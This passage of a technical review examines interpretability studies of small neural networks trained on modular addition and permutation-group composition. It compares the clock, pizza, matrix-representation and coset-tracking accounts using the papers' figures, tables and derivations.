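| 7 and 10 | −0.65 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 8 and 9 | −0.96 | −0.65 | −0.14 | −1.76 |

With frequency 1 alone, the best wrong answers score 0.84 against 1. With all three frequencies, the best wrong answers score 0.60 against 3.

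McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The required number of frequencies, m, grows with the logarithm of the modulus p, or O(log p). For a 50% chance of a margin of about 0.16m, the formula requires m > ln p, which is 4.1 frequencies for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113. Zhong and colleagues' Model A has three main frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues' network has five. The match is loose, since requiring a 90% chance raises the figure for p = 59 to 5.7, and McCracken and colleagues don't know which settings best describe a real network. Their proof is also heuristic, because it gives every frequency equal strength and approximates the cosine near its peak.

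McCracken and colleagues tested the growth rate by training networks without attention on moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers on moduli up to 4,013. Logarithmic curves fitted the number of learned frequencies well for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. The one exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding, which learns all of the roughly p/2 frequencies. Adding a trained embedding or a second layer reduces the number sharply, and the researchers say they don't know why.

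The evidence on exact cosets is mixed. Modulo 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, every architecture favoured frequencies that pick out exact cosets, and McCracken and colleagues take this as a sign that networks tend towards the exact theorem where possible. Modulo 91, they found all frequencies about equally common across 100,000 networks. They say this result led them to define approximate cosets.

McCracken and colleagues also prove that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets. The result adds little to the fits, because any single wave is positive on a run of neighbouring points on its own circle. They acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies the theorem and that the proof is short because of how they defined the term.

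The strategy is also too general to settle whether clocks and pizzas differ. Its model of the logits uses cos(w(a+b−c)), the factor that the clock and pizza formulas share, and leaves out the pizza's dependence on a−b. Zhong and colleagues could accept the whole strategy, because they already described both kinds of network as combining several circles. They disagree with the McGill group about how each circle produces its share of the logit. *A Geometric Calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar process in a language model, whose addition module finds the sum modulo each circle's period in parallel.

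Clock and pizza networks also share a circular structure. *Beyond Neural Collapse* derives this circle from the training process in a two-layer network without attention. In this theory, the output weights first settle at equal angles in a plane. Training then moves the embeddings into the same plane, while weight decay shrinks everything outside it. The derivation covers only one circle, and so one frequency, but McCracken and colleagues rarely saw a network rely on just one.

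McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues excluded from their phase diagram because the embeddings weren't circular. In a network trained modulo 91, they identified the frequency of each principal component of the embedding. Two components plotted against each other formed a circle if their frequencies matched and a looping curve if they didn't. An embedding made of ordinary circles can therefore look non-circular when the plotted components have different frequencies.

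### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues address the disagreement about individual circles by considering all the neurons of one frequency together. They treat these neurons' pre-activations for an input pair (a, b) as the coordinates of a point. With 100 neurons, the 3,481 input pairs give a cloud of 3,481 points in 100 dimensions. Their theorem relates the shape of this cloud to the neurons' phases.

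Suppose that every neuron has equal phases for its two inputs, so φ = ψ, although φ may differ between neurons. The addition formula for cosines then gives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

The two brackets are the same for every neuron, so however many neurons there are, their values depend only on these two numbers, which are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle. The cloud is therefore a flat disc, the pizza's disc of midpoints doubled in size.

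If the two phases vary independently, the brackets no longer combine, and the neurons' values depend on four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give a's position on one circle and b's position on another. The possible pairs of positions form a *torus*, the surface of a ring, which has one full circle for every point of another. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

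Neither case produces a clock, in which the neurons would receive cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). But the theorem assumes simple neurons, which contain no product of a and b, so the argument against the clock depends on whether the neurons of trained networks are simple.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one frequency in each of Zhong and colleagues' two saved models, frequency 17 in the pizza network (Model A) and frequency 21 in the clock network (Model B). They compared these with two networks of their own that have no attention, one that adds the two embeddings and one that places them side by side. In both saved models and the network that adds, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc. In the side-by-side network, four components each explained about 25%, as expected for a torus.

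A perfect clock's pre-activations would also need only two components, so the 99% alone does not rule out a clock. But in a clock, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point, so the 3,481 pairs would make only 59 points on a circle. In a pizza, pairs with the same sum spread out along a line through the centre, and together the points fill a disc, as Model B's did.

This was predictable for Model A, since constant attention adds the embeddings. The result is more informative for Model B, whose attention could have multiplied the inputs but mostly didn't at this frequency.

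In the version of their paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues scored the similarity of the networks' first layers to three shapes on a scale from 0 to 1, according to an unofficial summary. With constant attention, the first layers scored 0.988 against a disc and about 0 against the clock's circle. With trainable attention, they scored 0.974 and 0.012. Both scored about 0.7 against a torus, but a perfect disc would too, because it contains half of the torus's dimensions.

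Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their own networks and recorded which input pair (a, b) activates each neuron most. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b. In the networks that add embeddings, every neuron peaked on this diagonal. With either kind of attention, most neurons peaked on or near it, with somewhat more spread when the attention was trainable. In the networks that place embeddings side by side, the peaks were widely scattered.

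They also counted holes using *Betti numbers*, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Because a network gives only scattered points, they used persistent homology, which joins nearby points at gradually increasing distances and keeps the holes that last.

They did this for 100 networks of each type at each depth from one to three layers. The first layers were mostly discs in the networks that add embeddings and in both kinds of transformer, but were tori in the side-by-side networks. Later layers and logits were circles or discs. The discs among the logits are probably errors, because the method had missed a small hole in every case the researchers checked by hand.

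### How equal and independent phases lead to the two formulas

The shapes alone don't explain how a disc or a torus leads to a particular pattern of logits. The connection is easiest to derive if squaring replaces ReLU. None of the papers contains the derivation below.

Write x for wa + φ and y for wb + ψ. The square of the pre-activation is

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + cos(x+y) + cos(x−y) + ½·cos 2x + ½·cos 2y

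We multiply this by the output weight cos(wc + φ + ψ) and average over many neurons whose phases cover the circle evenly. A term averages to zero unless its phases match those in the output weight.

With independent phases, only cos(x+y) contains φ + ψ, so the logit is

½·cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's formula. The neurons have produced it without any multiplication by attention.

With equal phases, the output weight contains 2φ. The terms cos 2x and cos 2y contain 2φ as well, so they also survive. Together they contribute ½·cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b−c)), and the logit becomes

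½·(1 + cos(w(a−b)))·cos(w(a+b−c))

The first bracket is proportional to the square of the midpoint's distance from the centre, so this is a pizza pattern. Zhong and colleagues' formula uses the distance itself instead of its square. Repeating the average with ReLU gives exactly their formula, up to a constant, when the phases are equal, and exactly the clock's formula when the phases are independent.

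Networks can also lie in between. If the difference between φ and ψ varies around zero and its cosine averages κ, the squared version gives

½·(1 + κ·cos(w(a−b)))·cos(w(a+b−c))

At κ = 1 this is the pizza pattern, and at κ = 0 it is the clock pattern. So one kind of neuron with one rule for its output weights produces both patterns and every pattern in between.

This supports the McGill group's view that clocks and pizzas belong to one family. It also explains why Sager and colleagues found the clock's logits in networks without attention that receive their inputs side by side, because nothing in that design links the two phases. But it means Zhong and colleagues' two formulas describe a real difference in how networks behave, because only the pizza pattern has weak pairs.

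### How similar the two kinds of transformer are

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran Zhong and colleagues' two measurements themselves and concluded that the measurements only detect whether neurons have equal phases. Networks that add embeddings and those that place them side by side were at opposite extremes. Transformers with trainable attention covered a wide range between them, and those with constant attention were closer to the networks that add embeddings.

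They compared whole populations of networks using the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The table gives the values from their paper's appendix for the positions of the neurons' peaks and for the two measurements.

| Networks compared | Neuron peaks | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
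| Constant and trainable attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added embeddings and trainable attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Side by side and trainable attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Side by side and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Added embeddings and side by side | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two kinds of transformer are the closest pair in every column, but all the differences in the table, including theirs, are statistically significant. With tens of thousands of neurons, a test can detect differences too small to matter, and the 0.034 for the neuron peaks may well be one of these. The 0.775 for gradient symmetricity is harder to dismiss. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues correctly stress that neither measurement always identifies the type of attention, but gradient symmetricity still separates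 most of the networks.

Some of this gap may come from differences in training settings. The networks with trainable attention had three times the learning rate (0.00075 versus 0.00025) and 25 times the weight decay of those with constant attention. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of attention less well than Zhong and colleagues' experiments with the attention rate did.

The second and third rows raise a different problem. The main text groups the simplest possible pizza, which just adds the embeddings, with both kinds of transformer as nearly the same, but the appendix concludes from these figures that the transformers are "far from vector addition". The figures probably overstate the distance. A network that only adds embeddings has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1, so its whole population sits at one value, and this kind of discrepancy is large whenever two populations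 barely overlap, even if the gap between them is small. But the paper can't use small discrepancies as evidence of sameness and ignore large ones.

The main text and the appendix also differ in places. For the neuron peaks of the two kinds of transformer, the main text gives a discrepancy of 0.0237 and the appendix 0.0338. When the researchers located each neuron by the centre of its activity instead of its peak, the two figures were 0.0181 and 0.0210. The number of networks is 703 across all four types in the main text, but 703 of each type in the appendix. The two kinds of transformer are the closest pair whichever figures are right.

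Trainable attention does multiply to some extent. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer neurons in these transformers add a second-degree wave in a+b to their simple wave, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity. In their workshop paper, they conclude that both architectures contain both patterns, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in later layers and in the logits. This claim is weaker than the statement that the clock doesn't occur in practice.

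These neurons may matter even though there are few of them, because the disc in Model B is hard to reconcile with its behavior. If two components explain 99% of the variance and the phase differences vary around zero, a typical difference is at most about 11°, and κ is at least 0.98. The logit of the right answer should then depend heavily on a−b. Yet Model B had a high distance irrelevance, and its accuracy did not depend on a−b.

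Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute high scores to neurons whose phases differ and to frequencies that compensate for one another's weak pairs. Differing phases can't explain them at frequency 21 if the disc is as clean as they report. Compensation by other frequencies would improve accuracy, but each circle's contribution to the right answer would still depend on a−b. Model B's other frequencies may be less disc-like, or the second-degree waves may have a large effect on the logits despite their small share of the variance. An ablation that removes only the second-degree part from Model B's neurons could separate these possibilities by showing whether weak pairs appear.

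In a second workshop paper, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues call the clock and pizza circuits topologically and geometrically equivalent. The Betti numbers support topological equivalence for the first layers of the two kinds of transformer. The side-by-side networks don't fit the description, because a torus and a disc have different Betti numbers.

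The full paper covers the side-by-side networks by treating the disc as a projection of the torus. On that view, all four types compute the same map from a torus to a circle and differ only in the intermediate steps. But the projection loses information that affects the answers, because the opposite pairs that a pizza network can't distinguish are still separate points on the torus.

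## The case that group networks multiply representations

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks that combine permutations use an algorithm that turns group elements into matrices and multiplies them. They call it *group composition via representations* and knew of no earlier description of it. They trained networks on seven different groups and concluded that every network uses this algorithm.

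### The algorithm and its trace formula

The algorithm works with an irrep ρ and has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output layer gives each candidate c the score tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)), where tr is the trace. This is the character of abc⁻¹.

When c = ab, abc⁻¹ is the identity, and the character has its highest possible value. In S3, for example, if a is the rotation 1→2→3→1 and b swaps corners 1 and 2, then the right answer swaps corners 1 and 3.

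| Candidate c | abc⁻¹ | Score from the two-dimensional irrep | Score from the sign irrep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 and 3 | Identity | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Either of the other swaps | A rotation | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Identity or either rotation | A swap | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The two-dimensional irrep picks out the right answer by itself because it is *faithful*, meaning that it gives every group element a different matrix. Only the identity therefore has the highest character. The sign irrep isn't faithful and can't separate the three swaps, but adding it increases the right answer's lead from 2 to 3. A network can use several irreps at once because the right answer gets the highest character in each of them.

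Only the second step needs a non-linearity. The trace in the third step is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), and the weights are the entries of ρ(c⁻¹), which the output layer can store.

The clock is this algorithm applied to the cyclic group. In that case ρ(a) and ρ(b) are rotation matrices, the first column of their product contains the clock's formulas for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is twice the clock's logit. The pizza doesn't fit as neatly, because its logit also depends on a−b, while a character of abc⁻¹ depends only on a+b−c.

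### How a ReLU layer could multiply

The second step is the hardest for a network without attention, since its hidden layer only adds a number for a to a number for b and applies ReLU. For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could read the method directly from the neurons. If s and t are the signs of a and b, each either 1 or −1, then

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(−s + t) = 2st

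Their main network used seven neurons of these four types, and other networks often used exactly four. (Their printed formula has plus signs throughout, which would give the same total for every pair. The output weights they report have the right signs.)

This circuit multiplies, but only the numbers 1 and −1. Each neuron responds to one combination of even and odd permutations, so at this size one could equally say that it detects which coset of the even permutations each input belongs to.

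It is harder to explain how the network multiplies larger matrices. Chughtai and colleagues point out that most of their matrices contain only the entries 0, 1 and −1, and that four ReLU neurons can multiply two such entries if each neuron also subtracts 1 before the ReLU. But their network's hidden layer has no bias term that could subtract 1, and its embeddings contain almost nothing that could act as a bias. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices entry by entry would also take 64 products, and so 256 neurons, but the network used only 119 for its four-dimensional irrep. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that networks use a more efficient method of matrix multiplication, but they don't identify one.

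### Four lines of evidence

The main network had 128 hidden neurons and trained for 250,000 epochs to combine permutations in S5. S5 has six irreps besides the trivial one: the sign irrep, two of dimension four, two of dimension five and one of dimension six. One of the four-dimensional irreps is the *standard* irrep, which comes from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices just as the two-dimensional irrep of S3 comes from the 3 × 3 ones.

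Chughtai and colleagues compared the logits for all inputs and answers with the character of each irreducible representation (irrep). The correlation was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the other four. Together, the standard and sign characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with an approximation based on these two characters reduced test loss by 70%.

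This result concerns the network's output, so it is only indirect evidence about the multiplication. The logits of a lookup table that gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to everything else are also exactly a sum of characters, apart from a constant. They would have correlations of 0.09 with the sign irrep, 0.37 with each four-dimensional irrep, 0.46 with each five-dimensional one and 0.55 with the six-dimensional one. The trained network's use of only two irreps is therefore the informative part of the result.

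Each entry of an irrep's matrices gives a list with one number per permutation. The standard irrep supplies 16 of these lists and the sign irrep supplies one, out of 120 independent lists across all irreps. These 17 lists accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance in both embeddings and 94% of the variance in the output weights. In a random network, they would account for about 14%.

So the weights are combinations of matrix entries, as the first and third steps require. But a network can build such combinations without storing whole matrices. For example, a list with a 1 for every permutation that moves object 5 to place 2 and a 0 for the rest marks a single coset. Yet subtracting the list's average leaves a list that lies entirely within the standard irrep.

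The hidden neurons split into 7 for the sign irrep, 119 for the standard irrep and 2 that were always off. In the standard-irrep neurons, entries of ρ(a) explained 39.6% of the variance in activations, entries of ρ(b) 37.1% and entries of the product ρ(ab) 11.3%. The researchers isolated the part of the activations that depends on ρ(ab), changed its coordinates and recovered the 4 × 4 matrices with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

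Of the four lines of evidence, this one comes closest to showing a matrix product, but it is weaker than the tiny error suggests. The isolated part contains only combinations of the entries of ρ(ab), so a change of coordinates recovers the matrices almost exactly whenever enough of those combinations are independent.

The presence of ρ(ab) in the hidden layer also follows largely from the logits. Multiplying each matrix ρ(c) by the trace-formula score for c and adding the results gives a multiple of ρ(ab). Since the logits are weighted sums of the hidden neurons, any network of this design whose logits follow the trace formula must contain ρ(ab) as a weighted sum of its hidden neurons, however the network computes it.

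Chughtai and colleagues then ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of the network. Giving all 120 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.8.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the hidden layer's ρ(ab) part with the exact matrix entries | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the standard irrep's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign irrep's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer | 0.0009 |
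| Keep only the part of the hidden layer that the 17 output directions don't use | 4.80 |
| Remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |

Removing the parts that depend on ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone made no difference, so the network's answers depend on the ρ(ab) part. The ablations don't show how the network produces that part, because a network that reached the same logits by tracking cosets would fail in the same way if it lost ρ(ab).

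Stander and colleagues later failed to reproduce part of this evidence.

### The same measurements on seven groups

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on two cyclic groups (C113 and C118), the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides (D59 and D61), S5, S6, and the even permutations of five objects (A5). They trained four networks without attention and four transformers on each group. The table gives averages for the networks without attention.

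| Group | Hidden-layer variance explained by ρ(ab) | Test loss | Loss without ρ(ab) | Loss with only ρ(ab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 12.0% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.95 | 6.9 × 10⁻³ |
| C118 | 13.3% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.72 | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| D59 | 12.4% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.37 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| D61 | 12.5% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.00 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| S5 | 12.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.72 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| S6 | 9.0% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.17 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
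| A5 | 10.3% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.82 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Removing ρ(ab) ruined performance in every group. Keeping only ρ(ab) improved performance in five groups but raised the loss several hundredfold in the two cyclic groups. The loss rose even more in the cyclic transformers, going from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.255 for C118, which is still far better than chance. Chughtai and colleagues describe this restriction as harmless in general, but it hurt performance on modular addition.

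For the cyclic groups, one can also calculate how much ρ(ab) to expect. Applying ReLU to a simple neuron gives activations with about 37% of their variance in each of the two original waves and 11% in waves of a+b, close to the measured 12% and 13%. A ReLU neuron thus produces some of the product term from any sum of two waves, and the output weights can select that term and discard the rest. The calculation gives the same 11% whether or not a neuron's two phases are equal, so this measurement can't distinguish the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm.

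The sum over all neurons may equal the trace of a matrix product even if no group of neurons computes that product in a recognisable way. Whether such a network multiplies matrices depends partly on what one means by "multiply".

### Which irreps the networks learn

Chughtai and colleagues set out to test *universality*, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. They distinguish a strong version, in which the networks learn the same specific features, from a weak version, in which they share only general principles. They take their results as evidence for the weak version and against the strong one, because all their networks seemed to use the same algorithm but with different irreps.

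Fifty networks trained on S5 differed only in their random seed. Most learned two irreducible representations (irreps), usually the sign and standard ones, but some learned more. The other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Transformers learned fewer irreps than networks without attention, although they have more parameters.

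The researchers had expected networks to prefer simpler irreps, meaning those of lower dimension, but the networks did so only roughly. They often learned five-dimensional irreps when a four-dimensional one would have been enough. They also preferred the standard irrep to the other four-dimensional one, even though the other gives a lower loss for the same total size of weights.

The order of learning varied too. Networks usually learned the sign irrep first. The main network learned it around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. A network with the same set-up but a different seed grokked in two stages. Its test loss fell once it had learned the standard irrep, levelled off, then fell again after it had learned a five-dimensional irrep around epoch 100,000.

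Chughtai and colleagues also came across cosets when they plotted the main network's embeddings in two dimensions. The permutations formed clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup. The subgroup varied from run to run, and because the plotting method is partly random, they weren't sure the clusters meant anything.

### Why training favours irreps

The experiments don't explain why training produces weights made of irreps. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain this for a simplified network. Its neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, so the logit for c is a sum over neurons of (u(a) + v(b))²·w(c), where each neuron has its own lists u, v and w.

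The *margin* on an input pair is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any pair. Because larger weights would increase the margin without improving the solution, the theory fixes the total size of the weights. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that minimise the training loss approach the largest possible margin.

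The theorem of Morwani and colleagues assumes that:

- all of the group's irreps consist of real matrices;
- the network trains on every input pair;
- the size of the weights is the L₂,₃ norm, which takes the ordinary length of each neuron's weights, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root;
- the network has at least 2Σd³ neurons, where d is the dimension of an irrep and the sum runs over all non-trivial irreps;
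- for every group element except the identity, the sum of d^1.5 times its character over these irreps is negative.

The largest possible margin is then

2 / (3·√(3|G|)·Σd^2.5)

where |G| is the number of group elements. In every network that reaches it, each active neuron uses exactly one non-trivial irrep for all three of its lists, and every non-trivial irrep appears in at least one neuron.

The network must use every irrep to reach the largest margin, because all wrong answers must then have the same logit. In the S3 example, the totals were 3 for the right answer and 0 or −1 for the wrong ones. Doubling the two-dimensional irrep's score changes them to 5 for the right answer and −1 for all five wrong ones. In general, weighting each character by its dimension gives the wrong answers equal logits, and leaving out an irrep breaks this equality.

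Morwani and colleagues checked the predictions on S3, S4 and S5. Their S5 network had 2,000 squaring neurons. Each ended up with a single irrep, and the network's margin approached the predicted value. They also built a network that answers every pair correctly from memory, with two neurons per pair and no preference for any irrep. Its margin is smaller, so the irreps come from the pressure on the weights and not from the task alone.

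The theory predicts that every irrep appears, but the networks of Chughtai and colleagues mostly learned two of the six. Those networks differ from those the theory describes. They have 128 neurons, while the theorem requires 1,190 for S5. They use ReLU and ordinary weight decay, and they are trained on 40% of the pairs. They also have trained embeddings before the hidden layer, which Chughtai and colleagues suggest may encourage a network to learn few irreps.

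Results from modular addition suggest that embeddings affect how many frequencies a network uses. Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network without separate embeddings on addition modulo 71, and it used all the frequencies about equally, as their squaring network did. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trained embedding sharply reduced the number of frequencies.

For modular addition with squaring neurons, the theorem yields exactly the simple neurons of the previous section, with the same rule for their output weights. It also favours the clock pattern over the pizza pattern, though Morwani and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. At the largest margin, every input pair has the same margin, so no pair can be weak.

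### What gradient training reaches

A theorem about the best possible network doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses the training of a two-layer network with squared error. At first, the output layer memorises the training pairs using the hidden layer's random features. With weight decay, the hidden neurons then receive a signal about the right answers, and each begins to learn independently of the others. Finally, the neurons start to affect one another.

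During the independent stage, each neuron's weights change to increase an objective that measures how closely its activations match the right answers. For squaring neurons trained on all pairs, Tian proves that every local maximum of this objective lies within a single irrep, or within a matched pair if the irrep needs complex numbers. At a maximum for a real irrep of dimension d, the objective equals |G|/(8d). In S5, this value is 15 for the sign irrep, 3.75 for the four-dimensional irreps, 3 for the five-dimensional ones and 2.5 for the six-dimensional one.

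This fits the early appearance of the sign irrep and the absence of the six-dimensional one, though a higher peak isn't necessarily the one that more neurons reach. It can't explain why networks preferred one four-dimensional irrep to the other, because their peaks are equally high.

Training on a sample of the pairs may also matter. By another of Tian's theorems, a number of random pairs proportional to d²·|G|·log|G| is enough to preserve the peaks of an irrep of dimension d. This number is 2.25 times as large for the six-dimensional irrep of S5 as for a four-dimensional one. It is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the theorem doesn't prove that 40% of the pairs was too few.

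In the last stage, the theory predicts a push towards missing irreps, because once the hidden layer has learned some irreps, the landscape has peaks only at the others. The S5 network that grokked twice behaved this way, but most of the networks stopped at two irreps. One likely reason is the loss function, since a network trained with squared error must reproduce the targets exactly, which requires every irrep. Chughtai and colleagues instead used a loss based on the probability of the right answer, and a single faithful irrep with large enough weights can bring this loss close to zero.

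*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) covers arbitrary finite groups. It considers gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, on the average error over all inputs. From a random start, each neuron ends up tied to one non-trivial irrep with probability one.

### Why these theorems don't settle whether networks multiply matrices

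Morwani and colleagues, like Tian, predict that each neuron specialises in one irrep, and trained networks largely match this prediction. But the prediction covers only what the weights contain, not how a ReLU layer uses them. The proofs also use neurons that square their input, which makes multiplication much easier than it is with ReLU.

A network can compute a product from two squares, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. Morwani and colleagues use this identity to build a network that literally multiplies matrices and computes the trace formula exactly. It uses two neurons for each product of entries, so an irrep of dimension d takes 2d³ neurons. The four-dimensional standard irrep of S5 takes 128.

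ReLU produces the product term and many higher-order terms, which can mix irreps. The proof by Morwani and colleagues depends on the absence of such terms, so it doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks, though they think the result may extend to other architectures. In their experiment on addition modulo 71, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the power in a ReLU neuron's weights, compared with almost 100% for squaring neurons.

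The proof also restricts how a neuron uses its irrep. At the largest margin, a neuron takes one number from each input's matrix, xᵀρ(a)y for the first and yᵀρ(b)z for the second, where the vectors x, y and z are fixed for each neuron. Summing the products of these numbers over neurons with evenly spread vectors y gives xᵀρ(ab)z, an entry of the matrix product. With ReLU, the outcome depends on which vectors the network learns, and Wu and colleagues later found that trained networks have vectors from small sets whose members the irrep's matrices permute.

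## The case that group networks track cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, using the set-up of Chughtai and colleagues. They found that a typical neuron's pre-activation takes only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup. On their account, each neuron tests for a simple property of the product, such as moving object 5 to place 1, and the output layer combines the results.

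### The sign neuron

The simplest case uses the two cosets of A5, the even and the odd permutations. A sign neuron adds the left permutation's sign (1 for even, −1 for odd) to the negative of the right permutation's sign, then applies ReLU.

| Left permutation | Right permutation | Sum | After ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
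| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

The last two rows in the paper's list of cases are swapped, so the list shows the neuron firing for an odd left permutation and an even right one. The caption of the paper's diagram has them in the correct order.

If the neuron fires, the product is odd, but if it doesn't, the product may be odd or even. A second neuron with the opposite signs fires for the remaining odd products, so one of the two fires exactly when the product is odd. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

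For the sign, as before, the two readings hardly differ. But the sign only narrows 120 candidates down to 60.

### A neuron for one object and one place

A5 is unusual because the cosets of the two inputs always determine the coset of the product. Subgroups with this property are called *normal*, and the only others in S5 are the identity alone and the whole group. With any other subgroup, a network needs a different method. Stander and colleagues found that it pairs the subgroup with a *conjugate*, which is the same subgroup with the objects relabelled.

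Their example uses H1 and H5, the subgroups of permutations that leave object 1 and object 5 in place, respectively. The right permutation acts first and moves object 5 to some place k. This permutation's left coset of H5 identifies k. The left permutation then moves the object in some place j to place 1, and its right coset of H1 identifies j. The product therefore moves object 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k.

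The neuron gives these cosets the following values:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value, if this is j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value, if this is k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two values cancel only if j = k. If the right permutation moves object 5 to place 2 and the left one brings place 2 to place 1, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If the left permutation instead leaves place 1 fixed, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires.

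A single neuron can't be a perfect detector, because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero. Of the 25 equally common combinations of j and k, 5 give a sum of zero, 10 a positive sum and 10 a negative one. The neuron therefore outputs zero for 15 combinations, but only 5 of these move object 5 to place 1. As with the sign neuron, firing rules out the statement, but an output of zero doesn't confirm it.

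Adding a partner neuron with the opposite signs gives the absolute value of the sum, which is zero exactly when j = k. Otherwise it ranges from 2 to 8, so the pair still doesn't respond equally to every mismatch. Stander and colleagues say that other neurons for the same two subgroups assign the values to the cosets differently. These neurons can even out the response. Averaged over every possible order of the five values, the pair's output is 4 whenever j and k differ.

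### From 25 statements to one permutation

With five objects and five places, there are 25 statements of the form "object 5 is in place 1". Each permutation makes five of them true, and those five identify the permutation. Stander and colleagues examined the output weights and concluded that the networks encode permutations in almost exactly this way.

A neuron fires when its statement is false, and its output weights then put the 24 permutations that would make the statement true at a disadvantage. In an ideal version, each candidate loses one point for every statement that is true of it but false of the product. The right answer loses nothing. Counting the candidates gives this table, whose last column is the score that each one gets from the standard irrep in the trace formula of Chughtai and colleagues:

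| Objects in the same place as in the right answer | Number of candidates | Points lost | Character of the standard irrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 45 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 44 | 5 | −1 |

The number of points lost is always 4 minus the character. An ideal coset network of this kind therefore has the same logits, apart from a constant, as an ideal network that multiplies the matrices of the standard irrep. The two networks can differ only in their hidden layers.

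Given enough neurons, the method also works with other subgroups except A5. All the networks had at least a few neurons for subgroups that fix one object. Many used a mixture of subgroups, often with only one or two neurons for some of them. The S6 networks also used *exceptional* subgroups, which have the same structure as the ones that fix an object but don't fix any object.

The account can't cover all seven groups that Chughtai and colleagues studied, because C113 has only approximate cosets.

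### Searching every subgroup

The first clue was a neuron whose values matched the cosets of a 20-element subgroup of S5 known as F20. To test other neurons without relying on the eye, Stander and colleagues defined the *coset concentration* of a function f on the cosets of a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over the whole group)

The measure is zero if f is constant on every coset. The whole group counts as a single coset of itself and always scores 1, so a score below 1 means that some smaller subgroup describes the neuron better. A function unrelated to the subgroup would score about 2 for A5 and more for subgroups with more cosets. (The subgroup containing only the identity scores zero for every function, so a meaningful search has to exclude it.)

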